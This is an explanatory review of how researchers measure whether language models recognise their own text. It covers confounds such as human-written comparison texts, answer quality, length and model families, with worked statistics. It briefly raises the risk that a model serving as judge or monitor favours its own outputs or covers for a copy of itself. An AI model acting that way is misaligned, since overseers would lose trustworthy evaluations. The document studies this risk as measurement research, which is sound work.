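# Confounds in measuring whether language models recognise their own outputs

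## What a self-recognition test asks and why published results disagree

A self-recognition test measures whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can distinguish its own text from text written by a person or another model. The term does not imply that the model has a sense of self. Researchers have run these tests since at least 2023 on news summaries, essays, stories, code and answers to questions, and have reached different conclusions.

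Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three models summarise news articles and then asked each model which summaries were its own. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those by the other two models and by humans with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten newer models a text and a list of ten possible authors. The models named the right author 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on another, where guessing gives 10%. The age of the models cannot fully explain these different results. Panickssery and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored below 50% in a 2023 test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, which asked it to pick its own ten-sentence fable out of a pair.

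Developers increasingly use language models to judge, review and monitor the output of other models. A model that recognises its own text could favour it or, as a monitor, cover for a copy of itself. Panickssery and colleagues found that when they trained judges further to change their self-recognition, the judges' preference for their own summaries changed in the same direction. Researchers still dispute whether self-recognition causes this preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews work that traces most of the reported preference to flaws in measurement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a fair measure must first subtract how often the judge favours a similarly wrong answer by another model.

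### From texts to a score

To run a self-recognition test, researchers collect texts, show them to a model, ask it who wrote them, and score the answers. Panickssery and colleagues had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries, then adjusted the models' punctuation and opening capitals to match the human summaries. Each model then acted as the *evaluator*, the model that is asked who wrote the texts. The *generator* of a text is the model or person that wrote it, and a *comparison text* is any text in the test that the evaluator did not write. The evaluator judges in a new conversation with no record of the earlier one, so it has to rely on the text itself and whatever it learned in training about texts of that sort.

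In the *pairwise format*, the evaluator sees its own text next to a comparison text and picks the one it wrote. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) show the evaluator a user's request and two responses, explain that one response is the evaluator's own from another conversation, and ask, "Which response is your original output?" The evaluator must reply "1" or "2". In the *individual format*, it sees one text, and the question is, "Is this response your original output?"

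The *multiple-choice format* comes in two versions that test different things. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, showed two, three or five answers to the same question and in effect asked "Which of these did you write?", while Bai and colleagues showed a single text and asked "Which of these ten models wrote it?" Answering the second question requires knowing how nine other models write. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so an evaluator that always recognised its own and guessed among the other nine authors for the rest would name the right author only 20% of the time. A score of 10% or 11% is therefore compatible with some self-recognition, which would barely raise the overall figure. It is more telling that only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves.

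The same ability can produce different scores in different test formats, so scores can't be compared directly across formats. Davidson and colleagues put theirs on one scale with a simple statistical model, which assumes that the evaluator scores each text for how much it resembles its own work and picks the text with the highest score. Scores for comparison texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the score for the evaluator's own text has mean X and the same standard deviation. If X is 0, the evaluator is guessing, and as X grows, its accuracy approaches 100%. With two texts, accuracy is Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 40% with five texts corresponds to the same X as about 69% with two.

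The same reasoning applies to the individual format. An evaluator that labels a text as its own whenever the text's score exceeds X/2 is right Φ(X/2) of the time, so an X that gives 78% accuracy on pairs gives only 71% on single texts. Some drop in accuracy from pairs to single texts is therefore expected even if X stays the same.

The experimenter also chooses what to score. Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one they compute a probability, called a *token probability*, for every token in their vocabulary. An evaluator that writes "1" may have given "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.3. The experimenter can score the written answer as right or wrong, or compute a token-probability score, here 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. Panickssery and colleagues used the probabilities. Davidson and colleagues used written answers because companies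 rarely release the probabilities.

The *hit rate* is the share of the evaluator's own texts that it claims. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of comparison texts that it claims. The *chance level* is the score that guessing would earn: 50% for a pair, 10% for a list of ten names. *Balanced accuracy* averages accuracy on the evaluator's own texts and accuracy on comparison texts:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [hit rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)]

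A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure, whatever the mix of texts, but its ordinary accuracy depends on the mix. In a test on computer code in *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), the evaluator had written a third of the programs, so answering "no" every time would have scored 66.7% on ordinary accuracy. In Bai and colleagues' yes/no task, it would have scored 90%.

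### A confound depends on the claim

In a self-recognition test, a confound is a cue that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the experimenter wants to demonstrate. If the concern is that a model reviewing code will be lenient on its own programs, the experimenter only needs to show that the model can identify those programs in use, by whatever cue. If its programs were always the longer ones, the model could identify them by length, and length would not be a confound.

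Self-knowledge is the stronger claim that a model has learned what its own writing is like and uses that knowledge to recognise it. Correct answers that don't require this knowledge are not evidence for the claim. For example, a model that credits itself with whichever text seems better (the quality heuristic) will seem good at recognising its own writing when the other text comes from a weaker model, even though it uses no information about its own style.

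In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) distinguish "true" self-recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own writing style, from the ability to detect a consistent difference between two sets of texts or to tell more human-like prose from less human-like prose. They compared a small chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its base model, a text predictor that hasn't had the extra training that makes it an assistant. If recognition depends on knowledge acquired in that training, the base model should fail, and it did. In the individual format, against human text, the chat model scored between 57% and 66% on three of four datasets and 52% on the fourth, while the base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on all four. This is consistent with self-knowledge, but the chat model may also have scored higher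 because chat models are better at answering questions of any kind.

Length can be a confound or part of real self-recognition, and the two are hard to tell apart. On news summaries, the chat model's texts tended to be long, and it picked the longer text as its own. The base model's texts were also long, but it attributed the longer text to someone else. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model's use of length may reflect real knowledge of its own habits rather than a confound. But a model that habitually picked the longer text, whoever wrote it, would behave the same way. Distinguishing these explanations requires an evaluator whose own texts are short. Barkhordar and Thapa tested one, DeepSeek-V3, whose programs were nearly always the shorter of the pair. It picked the other model's program as its own about 70% of the time.

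Recent evidence supports the practical claim much better than the claim of self-knowledge. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five models which model had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. The three best evaluators (Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) named the right company for 97.5% to 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The near-chance result of 2025 therefore no longer holds for the best models, at least when the task is to name one of these companies.

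However, none of the three did better on its own company's texts. Opus 5.5 identified 95.7% of Claude texts, compared with 97.7% and 99.7% of the other two companies' texts. This looks like general familiarity with how the big companies' models write, their own included. That familiarity is also coarse, since Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only 10.7% of all the texts in the test. It also attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, which is a very high false-alarm rate if the question is whether a Claude model wrote the text.

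The tests described so far rely on a model's answers to questions, but G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next token while it reads. Each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own responses than when reading those of any of the other four. Models could also report, when asked, that someone else had supplied part of their reply, but that ability relied on a different internal mechanism. A wrong answer to "did you write this?" is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal processing doesn't distinguish its own text from others' text.

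### Six studies and an attempt to reconcile them

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, showed models the opening of a human-written passage, had them continue it, and asked them to tell their continuation from the real one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the outcome as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. Davidson and colleagues adapted an idea from identity checks. They had models write "security questions" whose answers should reveal which model wrote them, then asked each model to find its own answer. The main studies' designs differ in nearly every column of the table.

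| Study | Models tested | Texts | Comparison source | Format | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B | News summaries | Humans and the other two models | Pairwise, individual | 73.5% for GPT-4; all three above 50% |
| Laine and colleagues | A range of models | Continuations of human-written passages | Humans | Pairwise | Mixed; some models clearly above chance |
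| Davidson and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Answers to model-written questions | Other models | Pairwise, multiple-choice (three or five texts) | No consistent self-recognition; models tend to pick the "best" answer |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Llama 3 8B, chat and base | Summaries, answers about articles, continuations | Humans and other models | Pairwise, individual | Chat model succeeds against humans; against other models it mostly fails once lengths are equal |
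| Bai and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Stories, explanations and opinion essays of about 100 or 500 words | Other models | Individual, multiple-choice (ten names) | 10.3% and 10.9% at naming the author; chance is 10% |
| St. Amand and colleagues | 21, from seven companies | Summaries, chat replies, safety-related answers, code | Other models | Pairwise, individual | Accuracy varies widely with format, presentation and kind of text |

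In August 2026, St. Amand and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by these differences in design. They ran the same models through different versions of the test, using 250 writing prompts from four domains. They compared the pairwise format with the individual one, and quoting the text in the user's message with *assistant-turn presentation*, which places the text in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. Accuracy had a higher median and a wider spread in the pairwise format than in the individual one. The same was true of quoted text compared with assistant-turn presentation.

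The change of format could reverse the conclusion about an individual model. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurate each evaluator would be against a generator of equal general strength, as measured by human votes on the Arena leaderboard. With quoted text, Qwen 3.0 80B scored 78% in pairs and 51% on single texts, a much larger fall than the roughly seven points that arithmetic predicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75% to 51%, while GPT-4.1 rose from 53% to 60%. Among these three, GPT-4.1 therefore ranked last in pairs but first on single texts. The average estimate across all evaluators was 60% in pairs and 54% on single texts, so there seems to be some recognition in both formats, though not much.

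These results show that design alone can produce disagreements as large as the published ones, but not which features of the published studies produced their results. St. Amand and colleagues used no human-written texts and no ten-way naming task, and they did not control for length. The 2024 summary study by Panickssery and colleagues and the 2025 naming study by Bai and colleagues differ in several respects, including the models, the texts, the number of options and the source of the comparison texts. The source of the comparison texts could matter a good deal by itself, because all three evaluators in the 2024 study most easily distinguished their own summaries from human-written ones, and the 2025 study used no human-written texts.

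## Choosing the comparison texts: telling oneself from humans is not telling oneself from other models

A self-recognition test needs texts to compare with the evaluator's own. Human-written texts are convenient because many datasets of articles, summaries and answers already include them. But models write in ways that people mostly don't, so an evaluator that sees its own text next to a person's can succeed by picking whichever looks machine-written, even if it can't tell its own text from another model's.

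Suppose an evaluator picks out its own text 95% of the time when the other text in the pair is by a human, and 55% of the time when it is by either of two other models. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, its pooled accuracy is (95 + 55 + 55) / 3, or 68%. This figure matches none of the three comparisons and could be mistaken for moderate self-recognition. The evaluator is excellent at telling machine-written text from human text, but barely better than chance at telling its own text from another model's. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of comparison texts. It would be 75% if half of them were by humans and 55% if none were.

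An evaluator that detects machine-written text perfectly, but cannot otherwise recognise its own writing, scores 100% against humans and 50% against every other model. If the comparison texts come equally from one human source and two other models, its pooled score is 66.7%. A pooled score at or below this level could therefore come from an evaluator with no self-recognition.

### Results by source

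GPT-4's pooled score of 73.5% in the summary test by Panickssery and colleagues is above this benchmark. If the three comparison sources counted equally, GPT-4 must have averaged at least 60% against GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, even if it scored perfectly against humans. So GPT-4 did more than distinguish machine-written summaries from human ones.

Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries from human ones, but not from those by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-3.5 struggled to distinguish its summaries from GPT-4's. Human summaries were the easiest for all three models to tell from their own, so the models' scores above 50% reflect quite different abilities.

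It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was using knowledge of its own style. Panickssery and colleagues expected that the more a comparison source differed from the evaluator, the easier it would be to tell apart. But GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from those of GPT-3.5, which is also an OpenAI model. The quality heuristic would also explain why the weaker models had trouble telling their own summaries from those of stronger models.

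The summaries differed enough for Llama 2 to learn to tell them apart, but it wasn't using those differences before training. After training on pairs drawn from 500 articles, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both exceeded 90% pooled accuracy, so each must have averaged at least 85% against the other models.

### Tests with only human comparison texts

Some tests include no text from other models, so their results can't show whether a model can distinguish its own outputs from other models' outputs or only from human text. The best known is the continuation test in Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances.

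*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) reused this design as one of 15 tasks for 18 models. The evaluator continues the first 128 characters of a human-written passage. It is then given its own continuation and the human one under the neutral labels "ENTITY 1" and "ENTITY 2". In one version, it must identify which entity it is. In the other, it is given a new pair of texts and must match each to the right entity.

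The matching version requires no self-knowledge, because the labelled pair gives an example of each style and any careful reader can sort the new texts by resemblance. All three people in a pilot answered every item correctly, and Li and colleagues fixed the human score on the task at 100%. If those people saw the same passages as the models, they hadn't written any of them, so they can't have scored perfectly by recognising their own writing.

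To say which of the two writers it is, the evaluator must tell the machine-written text from the human one and also know that it is a machine. Knowing that is self-knowledge, but it doesn't involve knowing how this particular model writes. Li and colleagues compare the task to a person recognising, long afterwards, that they painted a picture and Van Gogh didn't. Both painters are human, so the equivalent test for a model would compare its text with another model's.

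Ackerman and Panickssery ran a test of that kind on longer passages from the same dataset. Llama 3 8B Instruct distinguished its continuations from human ones but not from other models' continuations. This was the only one of their four datasets on which it failed against other models even before they made the texts equally long. A simple control would show whether other evaluators have the same limitation. It would replace the evaluator's continuation with another model's and repeat the question. If the evaluator picks the replacement as its own just as often, the test measures detection of machine-written text.

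Some studies use terms for self-recognition to describe telling AI text from human text. Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, tested the "self-detection" of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on answers to computer science questions, but their prompt asked only whether an AI or a human had written the text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) likewise uses "self-recognition" for separating a model's news summaries from human ones, which it does with a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

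Burger and colleagues' results show that their task has little to do with self-recognition. The three models labelled 74 of 75 of their own ordinary answers as AI-written (99%), and 146 of 150 of each other's (97%). GPT-4 correctly classified only 12% of the human texts, and the other two models 72% and 68%. GPT-4's perfect score on its own answers therefore means little, since it also labelled 22 of the 25 human texts as AI-written.

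When Burger and colleagues told the models to disguise their style, the models detected a smaller share of their own texts (27 of 75) than of each other's (75 of 150). Gemini detected only one of its own 25 texts but 21 of GPT-4's. These differences are rough, with 25 texts per source and one judgment per text, but none of them suggests that models are better at detecting their own writing.

Distinguishing its own text from human text is also becoming weaker evidence that a model recognises itself, because models are getting better at detecting machine-written text in general. In tests by Desai and colleagues, accuracy at deciding whether a person or a model had written a document's prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Another current model, Gemini 4 Carbon, detected 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Such a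 model could score close to 100% on a self-recognition test that uses only human comparison texts, without using any information about its own style.

### The same problem in preference data

Experiments on which texts models prefer have the same weakness. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported an "AI-AI bias". They had a person and each of five models describe the same products, scientific papers and films, then asked those models to choose between a human description and a model's. The models chose the model-written product descriptions far more often than human judges did.

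Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these data to see whether the models had a further preference for their own descriptions. On products, a model chose its own description over the human one 78.8% of the time, but the models chose each other's descriptions over the human one 77.5% of the time, so the first figure alone would overstate self-preference.

To measure the difference properly, Żatuchin arranged the results in a table with one row for each model that wrote and one column for each model that chose, and fitted this equation:

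share choosing the model's text = overall level + writer effect + chooser effect + γ (only when writer and chooser are the same model)

The writer effect captures descriptions that every model tends to choose, and the chooser effect captures a model's general tendency to choose machine-written text. The remaining term, γ, is the own-model premium. In a complete table, it equals the average of the diagonal cells, where the writer and chooser are the same model, minus the average of all the other cells.

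Across the three datasets, the self-premium γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin recalculated it for all 120 possible ways of assigning which chooser counted as "self" for each writer. Seventeen gave a premium at least as large, so the result is compatible with no premium. The study would very probably have detected a premium of five points but could easily have missed one of two or three. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer bears on its business.

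This analysis measures preference, not recognition, and a model might recognise its own text perfectly without favouring it. The method carries over to recognition tests, because with only human comparison texts there are no other cells to subtract, and a preference for all machine-written text can't be distinguished from a preference for the model's own.

### What a base model's failure rules out

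Ackerman and Panickssery give the best defence of human comparison texts. They argue that chat models come to write alike because they go through similar post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even a model that knew its own style might therefore fail to distinguish its texts from another chat model's. So they used human text for comparison in most of their work, and looked for other evidence that successful models were doing more than telling human text from model text.

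The paper's main evidence comes from comparing Llama 3 8B's chat and base models in the individual format. An answer counted as correct when the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human-written text.

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers about Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
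| Continuations of human-written passages | 65.8% | 48.5% |

Only the chat model's 52.3% on the Wikipedia answers is within the range of luck.

The base model's failure is evidence that the chat model does not succeed only by detecting that some texts are less like the human writing it was trained on. The base model was also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it should have been able to do the same. Ackerman and Panickssery also found little relation between the chat model's answers and how predictable each text was to it. The chat model seems to have acquired whatever signal it uses, or the ability to report it, in post-training.

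Post-training could teach a model how it writes in particular, or how AI assistants write in general and that it is one. Either kind of knowledge would help it distinguish its own texts from human ones. A model with only the general kind should fail to distinguish its texts from those of other chat models, but a model that knows its own style could also fail if the texts were too similar. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts in the paired tests to the same length, the chat model lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its texts from those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, though it could still distinguish them from human texts. They read this as consistent with true self-recognition among similar writers, but it is equally consistent with the model only detecting assistant-style text.

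The comparison has a weakness besides the base model's general difficulty with answering questions. Each model judged its own texts, so the two models had different tasks. The base model was trained to imitate mostly human writing, so its texts may have been harder to tell from human ones. Base and chat versions of a model can write very differently. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that could tell the texts of a small Qwen base model from those of its chat version 96.8% of the time. A fairer comparison would give both Llama models the chat model's texts and ask which ones an AI assistant wrote. If the base model failed at that too, its failure in the original test would be weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

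The choice of human comparison texts also limits what researchers can conclude from a model's internals. Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts, one by the chat model and one by a human, that the model had judged correctly, and computed the average difference in its internal activity between its own texts and the human ones. Adding this difference to the model's internal activity made it claim almost any text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. The difference is clearly connected to claiming authorship, and it is associated with words such as "my" and "I". But because every pair compared the model with a human, the experiment can't show whether the model is responding to its own style or to assistant style in general.

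### Which texts count as the evaluator's own

So far "own" has meant that the evaluator and the generator are the same model, which is how Panickssery and colleagues define it. Broader definitions exist, and the right one depends on the purpose of the test. If the concern is that a monitor will hide misbehaviour by a copy of itself, "own" should cover text from the same model and perhaps its close relatives. If a teacher wants to know whether AI wrote an essay, "own" can cover text from any model.

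The score can change several-fold depending on whether a correct answer means naming the company, the model family or the exact model. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify the source of texts by 34 models from 11 companies, it named the right company for 59.9% of them, the right family (such as Claude Opus) for 41.0%, and the exact model for 10.7%.

The exact model is hard to identify because a model learns about AI writing largely from texts that existed before its release. Its own texts aren't among them, at least in the part of its training data that comes from the internet. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It and the other strong evaluators tended to name an older model from the same company instead. An evaluator that attributes its own text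 to its predecessor is correct only if "self" means the same company rather than the same model.

In preference data, a model's preference for its family's text can also look like a preference for its own. Żatuchin applied the same equation to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which two GPT and two Llama models answered questions with the help of a retrieved passage and a model-written one. The own-model premium was large, at 0.148 on a scale of how strongly a model relied on the model-written passage. But models relied on their siblings' passages almost as much as on their own, with averages of 0.595 for their own, 0.555 for a sibling's and 0.393 for the other family's. Most of the apparent self-preference could therefore be a preference for the model's family.

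What counts as the "same model" can also depend on the persona that developers or users give it. G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B write as one character and read the text as another. It was less uncertain about the next token when the two characters matched, and least uncertain when both were its default assistant. A test that generates texts under one system prompt and judges them under another may therefore weaken the signal it is meant to measure.

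The similarity of today's models complicates all of these definitions. Developers sometimes distil a stronger model by training a new one on its outputs, and the new model can inherit its style. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 to their Chinese developer, Moonshot, but attributed nearly all the texts by the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. Evaluators cited the same dry wit in Kimi K3's texts as in Claude's, which fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models.

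A Claude evaluator would therefore probably appear much better at recognising Claude's texts if the comparison texts came from Kimi K2.5 than if they came from Kimi K3. An evaluator that mistakes a Kimi K3 text for Claude's may still represent Claude's style accurately.

### A table of evaluators and generators, with an outside classifier

Because results depend so much on the comparison source, a study should report every combination of evaluator and generator in a table and treat any average as secondary. The code test by Barkhordar and Thapa shows what an average can hide. Each row below gives one evaluator's accuracy at picking its own program out of a pair.

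| Evaluator | Against GPT-5 | Against Claude Haiku 4.5 | Against Gemini 2.5 Flash | Against DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 47.9% | 45.1% | 78.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | – | 39.5% | 83.9% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 64.1% | – | 81.2% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 31.0% | 29.3% | – | 30.3% |

Claude Haiku could tell the programs apart but often claimed the wrong one. It scored far above chance against DeepSeek and far below chance against GPT-5, so its average of 51.6% does not mean it was guessing. The other three evaluators all scored around 80% against DeepSeek, probably because of something about DeepSeek's programs, such as their brevity, rather than because each evaluator recognised its own work.

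In a pairwise table like this one, the evaluator is always one of the two authors, so the table alone can't separate recognition from a preference for one of the texts. One remedy is to ask a third model which of the two programs it wrote, even though it wrote neither. If it also picks Claude Haiku's program over DeepSeek's 84% of the time, Claude Haiku's score is not evidence of self-recognition.

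The individual format produces a more useful table. Every evaluator judges texts by every model, including itself, and each cell holds the share of texts that the evaluator labels as its own. The own-model premium is the average of the diagonal cells, where evaluators judge their own texts, minus the average of the other cells, as in Żatuchin's analysis. The subtraction removes both an evaluator's general tendency to label texts as its own and the effect of texts that every evaluator labels as its own.

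Human texts belong in a separate column outside this calculation, because no evaluator wrote them. Suppose an evaluator claims authorship of 80% of its own texts, 76% of other models' texts and 10% of human texts. Separate columns would show that its balanced accuracy is 85% against humans but 52% against other models.

Such a table should include more models before it includes more texts. Żatuchin calculated that, with 200 trials per cell, a study of five models would detect a five-point premium 66% of the time and a study of eight models 86%. A five-model study would need about 3,000 trials per cell to reach 85%, because extra trials don't average out the idiosyncratic differences between models. These figures come from preference data, but recognition scores also vary from cell to cell, as the code results show. Including at least two models from each of several companies would also separate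 the effect of being the same model from the effect of being in the same family.

An evaluator may score near 50% because it cannot use the differences between the texts or because the texts hardly differ. A separate classifier, trained on labelled examples from each source, helps to distinguish these two cases. Sun and colleagues trained one on 10,000 texts from each of five chat models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new texts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. For four smaller chat models, accuracy was 96.3%, and it fell only to 93.0% when the prompts asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words. Texts from different companies' models therefore differed enough for a classifier to usually identify their source, even when they were similar in length.

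Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, Sun and colleagues' classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it chose between two sizes, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. When the same model wrote all the texts with different settings for choosing the next token, such as more or less randomness, the classifier did little better than chance, so those settings probably don't create a different "self" for the purposes of a test. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even the order of the training data can affect a model's writing, based on models trained from scratch with other differences removed.

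An evaluator's score of 55% therefore means different things in different cells. It may be a fair share of what is possible against a sibling that a trained classifier can distinguish only 63% of the time, but it is close to complete failure against a model that the classifier distinguishes 99% of the time. Barkhordar and Thapa found a gap like the second after removing comments, type hints and local variable names from the programs. A simple classifier could still tell GPT-5's programs from other models' 93% to 96% of the time, but no model they asked exceeded 58% on those pairs.

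An evaluator could recognise its own writing more accurately than the classifier does, although researchers sometimes treat the classifier's accuracy as a ceiling. A better classifier might detect differences that the current one misses, and an evaluator might have information about its own writing that the classifier's training examples don't contain. The classifier also has an advantage, because it learns from thousands of labelled texts while the evaluator is usually given none. With only ten training examples, the classifier for the four smaller chat models reached 40.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A high classifier score therefore shows that the texts are distinguishable, but not that an untrained evaluator should be able to distinguish them.

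## Cues in the text that pass for recognition: quality, length and formatting

Even when every comparison text comes from another model, it can differ from the evaluator's own text in quality, length or formatting. An evaluator can use any of these differences to answer correctly without recognising its own style. Quality is the most serious confound because models vary widely in ability, so one text in most pairs is better than the other.

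### Claiming the better answer

Davidson and colleagues found clear signs of this in a 2024 test that used "security questions" written by models. All ten models answered the questions without knowing what the answers were for. One question asked for an invented entity with three unique attributes, and another asked how many times the letter "e" occurs in a sentence.

When shown pairs of answers, models generally picked the stronger model's answer as their own. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, which looks like strong self-recognition, but GPT-3.5 also usually picked Opus's answer, choosing its own only about 30% of the time. The order of preference was roughly the same whichever model was judging, and it resembled the ranking on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, with GPT-4 as the clear exception.

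Davidson and colleagues then changed only the question in the prompt, asking which answer the model preferred instead of which it had written. Some individual scores shifted, but the overall pattern stayed the same. They suspect that post-training is responsible. Developers train chat models to produce answers that people rate highly, so a model may treat any highly rated answer as one it would have written. If raters at different companies have similar tastes, those companies' models would also learn similar rankings. This is a conjecture, since the study did not independently measure how good the answers were.

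In another experiment, they hid the questions and paired answers to two different questions. This should preserve each model's style but make it harder to judge which answer is better. Many models' scores moved towards 50%, which suggests that much of the original pattern came from comparing answers to the same question. Unrelated content could also make two styles harder to compare, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the models were relying on quality.

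Averaging two evaluators' scores helps to separate recognition from a shared ranking. Suppose Opus and GPT-3.5 each claim the answer they judge better, and they agree that Opus's is better in 80% of pairs. Opus then scores 80% and GPT-3.5 scores 20%, an average of 50%. Self-recognition would raise both scores and so the average. The measured average for this pair is 59%, which is some evidence of recognition, but GPT-3.5 may just be a worse judge of quality. If Opus's answers were always better, and Opus identified them as better 88% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 70% of the time, the scores would be exactly 88% and 30%, which average 59%, without any recognition.

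The average is still a useful first check when every model in a study is paired with every other. In the code test described earlier, the twelve scores ranged from 29% to 84% but averaged 51%.

### Estimating accuracy at equal quality

St. Amand and colleagues used scores from Arena to measure the effect of quality. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into an Elo score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of votes between them. The scores in this study ran from 1211 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1453 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Elo distance* of a test is the evaluator's score minus the generator's, so it is positive when the evaluator is the stronger model.

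They then fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = α + β × Elo distance

The slope β is the same for every evaluator, but the intercept α is separate for each combination of evaluator and kind of text (summaries, chat replies, safety-related answers or code). The slope therefore depends only on how an evaluator's accuracy changes as the generators get stronger or weaker, not on whether some evaluators are better overall.

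When the pairs of texts were quoted in the user's message, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which the evaluator outranked the other generator. An evaluator that scored 60% against an equally rated generator would score about 75% against one 100 points weaker and about 45% against one 100 points stronger. The choice of opponent alone could therefore make it look good at recognising itself or worse than guessing. Evaluators would show a similar trend if they simply claimed the text that people would vote for, since a 100-point lead raises a model's expected share of votes by 14 percentage points.

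Elo distance explained 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy (R²) within each evaluator and kind of text, depending on the format and presentation. The remaining variation includes chance, differences in length, and cases where a generally weaker model wrote the better answer, so not all of it can be attributed to recognition.

Showing one text at a time does not remove the quality heuristic, because an evaluator can still judge whether a text is good enough to be its own. The slope for quoted single texts was only 0.06, but much of the difference between this and the slope for pairs comes from the scoring. Balanced accuracy gives half its weight to the evaluator's own texts, and the strength of the other generator can't affect that half. After allowing for this, the slope for pairs was about 1.3 times as steep as for single texts.

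The intercept estimates accuracy at equal strength, and it averaged 0.599 in pairs and 0.540 on single texts when the text was quoted. It matters most for self-recognition because an evaluator that relied only on quality would score 50% at equal strength if Elo measured quality perfectly. In pairs, 21 of 23 evaluators had intercepts above 0.5, 17 of them with a 95% interval entirely above it. On single texts, 19 of 23 were above 0.5, all with intervals entirely above it. Most evaluators therefore did somewhat better than the quality heuristic predicts.

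The correction greatly changed the result for Llama 3.1 8B. In pairs, it scored significantly below chance on several kinds of text, yet its intercept was 0.643, higher than those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was the weakest model with an Arena score, so its opponents were nearly always stronger. But the next weakest model with a score was 82 points above it, so the study never tested Llama 3.1 8B against a known equal. Its intercept depends on assuming that the line continues straight beyond the data and has the same slope for every evaluator.

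St. Amand and colleagues also analysed separately the tests in which the two models were within 20 Elo points of each other. Across all pairs, stronger evaluators had appeared much better at recognising their own outputs, with correlations between Elo score and accuracy of 0.58 to 0.80. Among closely matched models, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. Much of the apparent advantage of strong models had therefore come from facing weaker ones. A few evaluators, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still did well in closely matched pairs. When evaluators judged single texts, the correlations varied widely, from −0.47 for summaries to 0.48 for code.

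This restriction leaves few tests, and a larger share of them compare models from the same company, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are six Elo points apart. Such models may be unusually hard to tell apart, or may differ in ways unrelated to self-recognition. St. Amand and colleagues also warn that Elo is a rough proxy for quality, because two models with equal scores can differ on a particular task. They did not control for the length or correctness of the texts.

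Another problem with using people's votes is that a model may rate text differently from people. Post-training shapes both what a model writes and what it rates highly, so it might rate its own text above that of an equally popular rival and claim it for that reason. The intercept would then be above 0.5 even though the model was still using the quality heuristic.

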